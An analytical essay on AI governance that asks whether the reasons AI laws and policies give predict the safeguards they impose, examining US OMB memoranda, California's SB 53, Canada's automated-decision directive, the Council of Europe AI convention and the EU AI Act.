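# Does the Justification an AI Law Gives Predict the Safeguards It Imposes?

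## What counts as a justification and what counts as a safeguard

Governments regulate artificial intelligence through statutes, regulations and rules for their own agencies. The number of US state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024, according to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI policy forms. Most of these laws and rules include a justification, which is the reason lawmakers or officials give for acting. They also impose safeguards, which are duties such as testing a system, telling people about it, letting a human review its output or reporting accidents. People who argue over whether AI policy should be about civil rights, safety, economic rivalry or catastrophe usually assume that the safeguards follow from the justification.

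Two memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, show why the assumption that justifications predict safeguards needs checking. In March 2024 OMB issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Georgetown University's AGORA archive of AI laws reproduces. Its stated concern was risk to "the rights and safety of the public". In April 2025, under a new president, OMB replaced it with *Memo 25-21* (2025), which led with "global AI dominance" and economic competitiveness. Yet both memoranda require agencies to complete an impact assessment, a written examination of what an AI system could do to the people it affects, covering the system's purpose, expected benefit, data quality and possible harms. A reader who knew only the main reasons given would probably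 have expected the second memorandum to drop the assessment.

### Four families of justification

A rights-based justification rests on something people are already entitled to, such as equal treatment, privacy or a fair hearing. These entitlements can be violated without injury, so if a biased system refuses someone a loan, they have a complaint even if the refusal leaves them no worse off. A safety-based justification, by contrast, depends on injury or damage, typically from systems that fail or that people misuse. A competitiveness-based justification concerns growth, talent and national position, and the danger it addresses is too little AI, or AI that other countries control.

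A catastrophic-risk justification is a safety argument about rare, enormous events, so separating it from other safety arguments requires a numerical threshold. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the leading edge), sets one. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping human control.

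National security is hard to classify as a justification. It belongs with competitiveness when drafters worry about a rival country's lead and with catastrophic risk when they worry about a bioweapon, so a coder has to check which threat they describe.

Justifications turn up in several places in or around a legal text, and the places differ in how much they reveal:

- Titles often settle little. The short title of SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, names a method and no reason.
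- Findings are statements of fact and concern that American legislators place before the operative text. SB 53 has sixteen.
- Recitals do the same work in EU law, as numbered statements of reasons before the binding articles. *Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics* (2026) counts 180 of them in the EU's AI Act.
- A purpose clause is usually a single sentence near the start. Article 1 of South Korea's AI law, which CSET translated as the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), is a clear example.
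- The legal basis is the power under which officials act. OMB cited the AI in Government Act of 2020 in both memoranda, and both contain, in the same words, a demand for agency compliance plans every two years until 2036. That duty survived the change of reasons because it came with the statute.
- Signing statements come from the executive. California's constitution provides only for veto messages, as the lobbyist Chris Micheli explains in *2025 Session Governor Bill Signing Messages* (2025), but governors also use signing messages to record their intent. The messages bind nobody, though agencies and legislators generally follow them.

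### When one law gives several reasons

A coder could label SB 53's justification in three different ways, depending on the passage or document used. In the enacted text, which AGORA holds as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators begin with California "leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research", first mention catastrophic risk in the tenth finding, and identify it in the fifteenth as what "this act aims to address". The governor's staff announced the law under the headline *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), but in his signing message, which Industry Insider quoted, Newsom spoke of protecting "public safety, cybersecurity and national security".

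South Korea's purpose clause lists its reasons in one sentence: protecting human rights and dignity, improving quality of life, and strengthening national competitiveness. That order makes the law look rights-based. The US International Trade Administration's summary of the same law for American exporters puts national competitiveness first and ethical standards after it.

AI policies often mix aims. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the language of 91 policies matched five policy aims, on a scale of 0 to 100. The 20 policies they had picked as models of safety and security averaged 53.3 on that aim and 54.7 on national security. They found a similar overlap in 883 AGORA documents. Because the scores come from whole texts, including the duties, they are stronger evidence of mixed subject matter than of mixed reasons.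 Still, this much overlap would be unlikely if each law had a single purpose.

Some researchers who classify political texts allow only one category per item, while others allow two. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of public comments on US regulations, had a language model assign each claim to exactly one of twelve categories. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) allowed each parliamentary speech on AI and work to have both a primary and a secondary frame (the angle from which a speaker presents an issue).

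Coders who must choose one label without a good rule tend to disagree. When two annotators in *Framing the News* (2023) picked the main frame of the same 50 headlines, their reliability score was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement, and both had good arguments in some of the disputed cases. Three doctoral students coding 356 passages on foreign policy for *MDAF* (2026) reached 0.907 using a codebook with exhaustive definitions, mutually exclusive labels and worked examples. The two tasks differ, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the codebook.

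These cases suggest a workable rule for AI laws. The coder looks for the sentence where lawmakers state the document's purpose, wherever it appears, and favors it over titles, opening compliments and press releases. The coder then records the family of justification in that sentence as dominant, any others as secondary, and a real tie as a tie. By this rule, SB 53 is a catastrophic-risk law and OMB's 2024 memorandum is a tie between rights and safety. South Korea's act is rights-based with competitiveness second, though that ranking rests on word order in a translated sentence, which is weak evidence.

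The coder should also choose the label for a law's justification before reading its duties. A coder who has already seen an appeals procedure will tend to label the law rights-based, and the match between justification and duty will then come from the coder. For a similar reason, the annotators in *Meeting the Coming Wave* did not know a speaker's party or the hypotheses under test.

### The six parts of a safeguard

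Labels such as "impact assessment" or "transparency" are too coarse for the comparison. Gaikwad and colleagues point out that OMB kept the impact assessment in 2025 but removed the 2024 duty to tell people that AI had been used, so it is accurate to say either that the safeguards survived or that they changed. A safeguard has six parts that can vary separately: who is covered, what triggers the duty, what harm counts, what must be done, what an affected person can demand, and who enforces it.

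The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a short text cited here in its 2023 version, contains all six. It covers federal institutions and makes the senior official in charge of each program personally responsible. It places no duties on private companies and exempts a handful of independent offices, such as the Auditor General's.

The directive applies when a system in live use makes an administrative decision about a client, or a related assessment. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes an administrative decision as any that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive also covers systems that only support a human decision-maker. Other lawmakers use quite different triggers. California's is 10^26 computing operations in training, with extra duties for developers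 with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and South Korea's includes a list of uses ranging from drinking water to loan assessments.

Officials grade harm on four levels, from slight, brief and reversible effects at Level I to very high, irreversible and perpetual effects at Level IV.

Officials' duties depend on that grade. They must complete an impact assessment and publish the results before the system goes live, and the assessment determines their other duties. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would add formal approval to this step. Level I needs no peer review, while Level IV generally needs review by at least two experts. A low-level system may decide with no direct human involvement, but at the higher levels a human must make the final decision. The institution's deputy head gives permission to operate a Level III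 system, and the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration, gives it for Level IV.

An affected person gets less than this list suggests. Officials must give clients plain-language notice for systems above the lowest level, an explanation when a higher-level system contributes to refusing them a benefit, and information about any existing ways to challenge a decision. But these are instructions to officials, and the directive creates no new way for clients to complain if they never receive the notice.

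Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish a duty that an agency owes to its superiors within the institution from a right that a person can invoke. They found only the duty in North Carolina, where officials told agencies to notify people affected by AI but added that the instruction creates no enforceable right. Enforcement is also internal in Canada, where the Treasury Board can apply any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows and no outside regulator has a role.

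The stated objective of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is to reduce risks to clients, institutions and society and to make decisions more efficient and consistent, with procedural fairness among the expected results. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes the aim as "safeguarding the rights and interests" of people subject to automated decisions. This justification is based on rights, but the safeguard lets the person demand rather little.

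### What it means to predict

A justification predicts a safeguard if documents that give the justification impose that duty more or less often than the documents as a whole. In symbols, P(duty | justification) has to differ from the base rate, P(duty).

In an invented set of 100 laws, half are rights-based, half are competitiveness-based, and 60 require an impact assessment. Guessing "yes" for every law would be correct for 60 of them. If 45 of the rights-based laws and 15 of the others require an assessment, guessing "yes" for the rights-based laws and "no" for the others would be correct for 80. If the split is 30 and 30, knowing a law's justification doesn't improve the guesses.

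When a safeguard is very rare or very common, a useless predictor can look accurate. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a study that found explicit AI guardrails in nine of 407 AI-related federal funding notices. Guessing "no guardrails" for every notice would be right about 98 percent of the time, so a theory that predicts safeguards from justifications has to be more accurate than that.

A law justified by catastrophic risk will cover catastrophic harm almost by definition, so correctly predicting that part of its safeguards is not very informative. It is more informative to predict what action the law requires, what options it gives affected people, and who enforces it. Even accurate predictions don't prove that the justification caused the safeguards, since the same coalition may choose both.

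Three views differ on what such guesses would show. The first is that the reason for a law shapes its duties, so rights-based laws should lean towards notice and appeal, catastrophic-risk laws should lean towards testing and incident reports, and a change of reason should change the rules. The second is that the same requirements recur under new labels, partly because, as *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) argues, regulators can defend a risk-based rule as good for both innovation and safety. The third is that party control, industry pressure and legal powers determine both the reasons and the duties, so any link between the two should weaken once an analyst accounts for those factors.

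### Three ways of comparing

The closest comparison follows one set of rules before and after its justification changes, because the subject and jurisdiction stay the same. Impact assessments remained a requirement across OMB's two memoranda, but Colorado dropped them in May 2026, when it replaced its 2024 AI Act amid concern about overregulation, as the law firm Goodwin reported in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The weakness of this comparison is that a new president or a lobbying campaign usually arrives at the same time as the new justification, and the third view predicts the same result.

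A second design compares rules that govern the same subject for different reasons. Canada's directive and OMB's 2025 memorandum both govern a state's own use of AI in decisions about people, the first largely for the sake of fair procedure and the second for competitiveness. Both require an impact assessment before use. Studies such as Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins's *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), which covers the EU, China and the United States, make the comparison on a larger scale. In these comparisons the reasons differ, but so do courts, constitutions and administrative habits.

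The third design codes many documents at once, which is the only way to get a base rate. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) draws on one such project, in which MIT researchers scored more than 1,000 AGORA documents from 1 to 3 on how extensively each covered 24 kinds of risk and 14 economic sectors. Such scores measure only how much a text discusses a topic. Carvão and colleagues warn that their scores do not show whether a provision promotes, restricts or exempts the thing it mentions, so an exemption from testing and a duty to test could score alike. A fair test of whether justifications predict safeguards needs to code reasons and duties separately. It also needs to separate enacted laws from bills, because AGORA includes both and a sponsor can write duties into a bill that no legislature would pass.

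## The view that the justification shapes the safeguards

The best-known version of the view that a law's justification shapes its safeguards is in *Digital Empires* (2023) by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. Bradford describes three models of regulating digital technology. The American model is market-driven and favors innovation and commercial freedom. The Chinese model is state-driven and aims at political control and technological strength. The European model is rights-driven. Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, quote Bradford as basing the European model on "fundamental rights and the notion of a fair marketplace". They reject this reading of Europe, which they say most scholars share, and argue that the rights language disguises risk management.

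Bradford's models describe values, but each also suggests who should owe duties to whom. Where lawmakers trust markets, companies should have few duties before release beyond those they volunteer for, and courts should step in after something goes wrong. Where lawmakers want state control, companies should owe duties to the government, such as registering their algorithms, passing security reviews and policing content. Where lawmakers put rights first, companies should owe duties to the people their systems affect, including telling them that a machine judged them and letting them contest the result.

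These predictions hold only roughly. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms give users a way to switch the recommendations off, which looks like a rights-based duty in a state-driven system. A bigger difficulty is that the models describe whole jurisdictions, while justifications can differ between documents from the same jurisdiction. The United States counts as market-driven throughout, yet OMB dropped its 2024 notice duty once competitiveness replaced rights and safety as the main justification in its memoranda. The American model would not have predicted the 2024 duty, but the reasons given in each memorandum would have correctly predicted whether it required notice.

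The view is strongest as a limited claim about single documents, and it does not depend on drafters deducing articles from a preamble. The claim is that a law's reason settles who counts as harmed and what would put the harm right, and that many duties are pointless under the wrong reason. For example, telling people that AI helped to refuse them a loan does nothing to stop a bioweapon, and a rule that covers only models above a threshold of 10^26 training operations does not help an applicant whom a small statistical model turned down.

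### From the problem to the tool

Political scientists have a theory of how this selection happens. In 1989 Deborah Stone argued that people fight over policy by telling causal stories, which are accounts of who or what caused a harm. She sorted the stories by whether anyone acted on purpose and whether anyone intended the result.

Suppose a hiring system rejects women more often than equally qualified men. If lawmakers treat this as an accident, where nobody acted on purpose or meant the result, there is no one to regulate. If they think the developer deliberately trained the system on old hiring records but never considered what was in them, the harm is inadvertent, and testing is the obvious answer. If they think the employer bought the system to avoid hiring women, the harm is intentional and calls for liability and penalties. In Stone's remaining type, the mechanical, a machine faithfully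 carries out what someone built into it. Lawmakers will then want to know who set the rule, which makes disclosure attractive.

In 1993, Anne Schneider and Helen Ingram argued that officials choose policy tools partly by how they see the target population, meaning the group whose behavior or welfare a policy is supposed to change. They classified these groups by their power and public image. Powerful groups with a good image tend to get benefits and gentle tools. Powerful groups that the public distrusts get burdens that sound tougher than they are. Weak groups with a good image get sympathy but little else, and weak groups with a bad image get punishment.

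An AI company can fall into either of the powerful groups in Schneider and Ingram's theory. A competitiveness-based justification presents it as a national champion, which favors subsidies and voluntary standards, while a catastrophic-risk justification presents it as a reckless giant, which favors mandatory rules. The people an automated system denies benefits usually have little power, however sympathetic they are, so the theory would predict sympathetic language but weak remedies for them. Because power is one of the theory's two dimensions, evidence for it also supports the rival view that politics decides both the reasons a law gives and the duties it imposes.

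### Harm as a risk and harm as a violation

Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, gives a more legal account of the same process. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), she argues that when lawmakers describe harm from AI as a risk, they import "policy baggage," the tools and troubles that risk regulation acquired in fields such as environmental law. One inherited assumption is that people will use the technology, so the job is to fix it. Another is that harm should be measured, typically as the probability of an event multiplied by its cost, which favors harms that are easy to count. A third is that harm should be assessed at the level of the population.

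An invented example illustrates the last assumption. A benefits office decides 100,000 claims a year, and its clerks wrongly refuse 3,000. After the office installs software, wrongful refusals fall to 2,000. A risk manager would record a clear improvement and might reasonably stop there. But each of the 2,000 people wrongly refused still has a complaint, and the improvement doesn't give them an explanation, a hearing or money.

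Kaminski found this gap in most of the AI rules and proposals of the time. The article compares five: the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act, a US federal bill called the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a Washington State bill on government use of automated decisions, and a voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST. Impact assessment, under various names, is the central tool in all of them. Only the GDPR and the Washington bill let a person contest an AI decision. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would require companies to record whether they offer an appeal, but not to offer one.

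These results give mixed support to the view that a law's justification shapes its safeguards. The GDPR and the Washington bill both show strong concern for individual rights, as the view predicts. The draft AI Act, however, gave affected people no rights even though it aimed in large part to protect human rights, which Kaminski calls "odd". The final Act of 2024 does include a right to complain to a regulator and a right to an explanation of some decisions. Five documents are also far too few to estimate how often a law's justification predicts its safeguards.

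Kaminski's contrast suggests a better way to read justifications. A justification has two components, the interest lawmakers want to protect and the kind of harm they think threatens it. Lawmakers who name a right as the interest can still treat its infringement as a risk to be kept low across a population, or they can treat each infringement as a violation that someone must answer for. If Kaminski is correct, the kind of harm should predict redress for individuals better than the interest does.

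### What each family should lead to

The view makes its clearest prediction about rights-based laws because the safeguards they call for build on one another. These laws treat the victim as a particular person who lost something owed to them. That person needs notice that a system was involved to object at all, and an explanation to object well. They then need someone with authority to hear the appeal, and a remedy if they win. A rights-based law whose duties were all owed to a regulator would count against the view.

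The victims of an unsafe product are unknown until it fails, and an appeal doesn't undo an injury. Safety-based laws should therefore concentrate on testing before release, then on monitoring and recalls. Notice matters much less, since a pedestrian is no safer for knowing that the software braking an oncoming car uses machine learning.

On this view, lawmakers can't rely on lawsuits after a catastrophe, because the harm would be too large for any company to compensate. Only a few developers could cause such harm, which favors a threshold that covers only them, as in frontier-model laws such as California's SB 53. Lawmakers should also want reports of smaller incidents and near misses, because there is no long record of past disasters to learn from.

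A competitiveness-based law assumes that either foreign rivals or domestic regulation threaten the national economy, so this view predicts voluntary standards, supervised test sites, exemptions for small firms and limits on other regulators. Herbosch's *Beyond the False Dichotomy* discusses an extreme case, a ten-year ban on enforcing US state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 and the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1 that July. This prediction is the weakest of the four, because a government may also require testing to increase sales if it thinks people won't buy AI they distrust.

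All four families can justify an impact assessment, because anyone worried about a harm can ask an agency or company to document it. Finding assessments everywhere is therefore weak evidence against the view. The prediction has to concern duties that some reasons support much better than others, above all notice, appeal and remedy on one side and computing thresholds and incident reports on the other.

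### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty is a good test because its justification is less mixed than most. Its title names only human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and Article 1 aims to make activities involving AI systems "fully consistent" with all three (Council of Europe, 2024). The preamble also mentions prosperity and innovation, but the drafters left out the economic and market side of AI, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024).

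The duties fall on states, which must then arrange matters at home. The main ones are these:

| Subject | What states must do | How the duty loosens |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation (Article 14) | Ensure that records exist on AI systems that could significantly affect human rights, and that authorized bodies can see them | Affected people get the information only "where appropriate and applicable" |
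| Contesting a decision (Article 14) | Ensure that this information is sufficient for a person to challenge the decision | Covers only decisions that the system made or "substantially informed" |
| Complaints (Article 14) | Give people an effective way to complain to the authorities | Supports a general duty to provide remedies, which goes no further than a state's existing international obligations |
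| Procedural safeguards (Article 15) | Make the protections of existing law available to affected people | Applies only where the effect on human rights is significant |
| Notice (Article 15) | Seek to ensure that people know they are dealing with AI and not a human | Applies "as appropriate for the context" |
| Risk management (Article 16) | Adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, with monitoring and documentation | States choose the method, and testing before first use applies "where appropriate" |
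| Bans (Article 16) | Assess whether some uses need a moratorium or ban | No duty to adopt one |
| Oversight (Article 26) | Set up independent and impartial oversight with adequate powers and resources | The overseer need not be the body that hears complaints |

The duties mostly match the prediction. A person can obtain information, challenge a decision and complain, and the drafters gave remedies their own chapter. There is no computing threshold and no duty on developers to report incidents. The next chapter, on risk management, would fit in almost any AI law. This is consistent with Kaminski's distinction between treating harm as a violation and treating it as a risk. The drafters treated harm as a violation in the remedies chapter, where individual redress appears, and as a risk in the risk management chapter.

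Notice is the weakest safeguard. A state can meet Article 15 by making sure that chatbots identify themselves. But if a bank clerk refuses someone a loan on an AI system's advice, that person never interacts with the system and may hear of it only if the state decides that informing them is appropriate under Article 14. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, points out that people can hardly bring a legal challenge to a system they don't know about. Stoyanova also criticizes the requirement that effects be significant, because human rights law generally offers a remedy for small interferences as well as large ones. The treaty's text doesn't include a right to have a human review a decision. The explanatory report only gives human review as an example of a good safeguard.

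Earlier drafts fit the prediction much better. The first public draft, of June 2022, gave "AI subjects" a right to see relevant records, a right to human review and a right to know that they were interacting with AI. It also applied directly to private companies and provided for national supervisors whose proceedings could lead to a ban on a system. By early 2023 the negotiators had removed the provision that let these proceedings lead to a ban. In the July 2023 draft they cut the direct regulation of companies and most of the individual rights, and the right to know was narrowed to its present wording in the final text.

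The treaty's justification hardly changed in those two years, so it can't explain why the duties got weaker. Stoyanova reports that critics blamed the participation of states such as the US, but the negotiating positions are secret, so outsiders can't check this. The convention is also an imperfect test because the Council of Europe's mandate is human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the organization's legal powers may explain both the justification and the safeguards.

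### Private companies and ratification

The convention gives states the most latitude over private companies. A state must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, Article 3 lets the state either apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. According to the explanatory report, those measures can be voluntary and need no new legislation, so a state can join this human rights treaty while asking these companies only to follow a voluntary code. The treaty does not cover national defense, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

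Each state has to declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. The Dutch government's register page for the treaty, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists three declarations. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies, Ukraine chose other appropriate measures, and the EU will apply the principles and obligations through its AI Act.

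The convention is not yet in force. As of October 2026 the register listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU on May 15, 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member state. Until it takes effect, it is evidence of what governments were willing to write under a rights-based justification, but not of how they will carry it out.

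### The paperwork objection

A skeptic could accept all of this and still object that a rights-based text may produce only documents. The convention, for example, requires a state to report to the other parties within two years of joining, and the parties meet to discuss problems and make recommendations. These steps give the person who was refused a loan no way to complain beyond whatever procedure their own government provides.

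The 2021 draft of the AI Act supports the objection more strongly, because the type of harm determined who assessed a system. Kaminski notes that an outside body had to inspect high-risk systems that threatened physical safety, while providers assessed their own systems if the threat was mainly to fundamental rights. This partly supports the first view, since the kind of harm did change the duty, but it left rights with the weaker check. Regulators have decades of experience testing whether an elevator is safe but no comparable test for whether a system respects someone's dignity, so the protection of rights relied on companies' self-assessments.

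The best reply is that it matters whom the paperwork is for. An impact assessment that stays in a company's files helps the company and perhaps a regulator. Article 14 requires enough information for an affected person to contest a decision, so a court or an official can judge whether the information was enough. A safety-based law would have no particular reason to set that standard. Stoyanova adds another route to enforcement. The European Court of Human Rights regularly draws on other treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, so the AI treaty's principles could influence its judgments even though the treaty creates no court of its own.

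That reply supports only part of the view. It gives reason to expect rights-based documents to contain more duties that favor the affected person, and the convention contains such duties even in its weakened form. It gives much less reason to expect anyone to enforce them. Canada's directive on automated decisions, which has no outside regulator, has the same weakness. In both cases enforcement depends on courts, budgets and legal powers that the drafters mostly did not choose.

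## The view that the same requirements are relabelled

If rights-based texts produce mostly documents, the rights may never have shaped the duties. Mei and Sag (2025) argue this about EU law in *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, the August revision of the article that rejected Bradford's reading of Europe. They accept that rights language appears throughout EU law but call its function "managerial, not foundational". They argue that EU institutions use rights to soften technological disruption, manage geopolitical risk and keep the system in balance, whereas foundational rights would express people's moral autonomy or their democratic consent.

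Mei and Sag give a historical explanation. They place the EU's AI rules in a long legal tradition that grew out of the need to coordinate power across many separate jurisdictions. They trace American rules to decentralized authority, separate laws for each sector and a constitutional preference for innovation and individual autonomy. They want other countries to stop treating the European model as a moral standard to copy, though they don't recommend the American one either.

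The argument conflates the claim that EU lawmakers use rights as cover for other aims with the claim that the duties would look much the same if lawmakers had given a different reason. Only the second claim matters for prediction. It could be true even if every member of the European Parliament cared only about rights, because sincere lawmakers also copy existing requirements. One can test it by removing the rights language from a law and asking which duties a drafter with another reason would still have written.

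### Five fields of EU law

Mei and Sag compare the EU with the United States in data privacy, cybersecurity, healthcare, labor and disinformation, and conclude that EU rules mainly limit risks to institutions. Judging by the main EU laws, this claim seems much stronger in some of these fields than in others.

This view is strongest in cybersecurity. The EU's NIS 2 Directive requires hospitals, power companies and similar operators to manage security risks and report serious incidents to the authorities, but it gives the patients of a hacked hospital no legal claim of their own. Healthcare also fits. Software that diagnoses disease usually counts as a medical device, and its maker has to show that it is safe and performs as intended. The US Food and Drug Administration asks for much the same, which is a difficulty for the theory that there are two different regulatory logics.

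The evidence from disinformation law is mixed. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including risks to elections and fundamental rights, which is close to what Mei and Sag describe. But it also entitles users to a statement of reasons and a way to appeal when a platform removes their posts. In labor, the EU's 2024 directive on platform work gives delivery riders and drivers a right to have automated decisions explained and reviewed by a human. A law meant only to keep institutions stable would have little need for either protection.

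Privacy is the hardest field for the theory. The GDPR lets people see, correct and sometimes delete the data that companies hold on them. They can complain to a data protection authority and take it to court if they are dissatisfied with its answer. Leufer and Hidvegi, in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, treat the GDPR as a rights-based law and the AI Act as a departure from it that weakens the protection of human rights. Mei and Sag put the two laws in the same category. If Leufer and Hidvegi are right, the content claim holds for the AI Act but not for EU digital law as a whole, so the AI Act is the case worth testing in detail.

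### A market law with rights in it

The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow, and they give it no general power to legislate for fundamental rights. The AI Act's drafters therefore relied mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU align national laws so that its internal market works. They added Article 16, on data protection, for some rules on police use of biometrics. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2025) describes the Act as part of a product-safety regime that the EU justifies as internal-market regulation.

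Article 1 states the Act's purposes in the same order. It begins with improving the internal market and promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI, then adds a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. A coder who looked only at that sentence would put market integration, which is closest to the competitiveness family, ahead of safety and rights. Mei and Sag are therefore partly arguing against a label that scholars and EU officials gave the Act. Someone who took the label from Article 1 would have been less surprised by the duties.

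The AI Act's use of Article 114 as a legal basis is poor evidence of motive, because a lawmaker who cared mainly about trade would cite it, and so would one who cared mainly about rights and had no better power to use. Article 114 also did not dictate the Act's safeguards. The Digital Services Act rests on it too, and still gives users a way to appeal. The AI Act's drafters could have done the same, but they chose the EU's system for certifying goods.

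### What providers of high-risk systems must do

Under that system, the New Legislative Framework, legislators set general requirements for a product such as a toy, and private standards bodies turn them into detailed technical standards. The manufacturer checks the product against the standards, or in riskier cases pays an outside body to do so. The manufacturer then keeps a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. National market surveillance authorities can later inspect the product and order the manufacturer to withdraw it.

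The AI Act requires the same steps for "high-risk" AI. This category covers AI in products that already need this kind of certification, and listed uses in fields such as hiring, credit, education, policing and the courts. Kaminski and Selbst point out that this treats AI systems as products, though lawmakers could have treated them as bureaucratic processes. They call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law on the outside and technical standards in the softer middle. A joint committee of two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, writes those standards, so engineers and company representatives will decide much of what protecting a right means in practice.

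The table sets the Act's main duties on providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, beside their nearest relatives in product law.

| Duty on the provider | Counterpart in product-safety law | What the aim of protecting rights adds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Makers of medical devices run a similar system | Risks to fundamental rights count alongside health and safety |
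| Data quality (Article 10) | No close match | Checks for bias that could lead to discrimination |
| Technical documentation and logs (Articles 11 and 12) | The technical file | Bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask for the documents |
| Instructions for users (Article 13) | Instructions and warnings | Known risks to rights belong in the instructions |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Emergency stops on machinery | The overseer must be able to disregard or reverse an output |
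| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Performance requirements | Little |
| Quality management and conformity assessment (Articles 17 and 43) | The same procedure | Little, and most providers in the listed fields assess themselves |
| Monitoring and incident reports after sale (Articles 72 and 73) | The same duties for medical devices | Breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights count as serious incidents |

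Seven of the eight rows have a counterpart, which strongly supports the content claim. Data quality, the exception, also has a safety reason, because a skin-cancer detector trained only on pale skin is dangerous for people with darker skin. In most rows, the aim of protecting rights widens the range of harms that count but doesn't change the required action.

In *The European Union's AI Settlement*, a post on the Oxford law faculty's blog, Gauci, a practising lawyer in Malta, finds the same duties in EU rules against money laundering, which contain no rights language. Those rules require banks to assess their risks, have managers approve the policies, monitor continuously and report suspicious activity. Gauci thinks the AI Act is closer to them than to EU environmental law, which requires an assessment with public participation before a developer gets consent to build.

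Gauci's clearest evidence is Article 9, which requires providers to reduce risks until the remaining risk is "acceptable". That standard fits the population-level view of harm that Kaminski described in 2023.

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, partly defend the Act. They argue that EU law already weighs most fundamental rights against other interests, including a company's freedom to conduct business, so weighing alone doesn't show that lawmakers abandoned rights. On their reading of the Act, legislators and the Commission first weigh the possible harm to rights against the system's purpose. They then choose a ban, a set of duties or no action, whichever is proportionate given the costs to companies and regulators.

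The defense is weaker on who does the weighing. The Act defines risk as the "combination" of the probability and the severity of harm, but doesn't fix how to combine them. If they are multiplied, a 1 percent chance of a harm scored at 100 and a 50 percent chance of a harm scored at 2 both give a risk of 1. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies putting severity first, which would rank the first risk well above the second. But the Commission had not published a method, and Article 6 lets providers in the listed fields take their own system out of the high-risk category if they judge that it poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues call the likely result "risk hacking". The provider makes this judgment internally, without the hearing that a court balancing rights gives the person affected.

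*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that methods for managing risks to fundamental rights are less mature than those for health and safety.

### What a product-safety law would leave out

The Act's bans (Article 5), fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) and right to an explanation (Article 86) are harder to explain as relabelled product safety.

Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, originally banned eight practices:

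- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques;
- exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability;
- social scoring;
- predicting crimes from a person's profile alone;
- building face databases by scraping images indiscriminately;
- inferring emotions at work or in schools;
- sorting people by sensitive traits, such as religion, from biometric data;
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions.

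Product law also contains bans. The EU bans asbestos, for example, because it kills people. Some of the bans in Article 5 are unusual because they apply even if nobody is hurt. Officials may not use a social score to punish someone in an unrelated part of life, however accurate the score. Gauci, who otherwise reads the Act as administration, treats the bans as the exception. Risk still affects the scope of some bans, though. The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities apply only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely, and employers may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. Gasiola and colleagues explain the emotion recognition exception as a balance, in which a legitimate purpose moves an otherwise banned use down to high risk.

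Deployers, the organizations that use a system, carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment. This would be unusual in ordinary product law, where a toy shop does not reassess toys that already carry the CE mark. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must do the assessment for most high-risk uses, and so must any deployer that uses AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, list its contents, which include the process the system will serve, the specific risks to the people affected, human oversight, and the plan if those risks materialize, including arrangements for complaints. They observe that the assessment covers risks of harm, so it addresses rights only indirectly.

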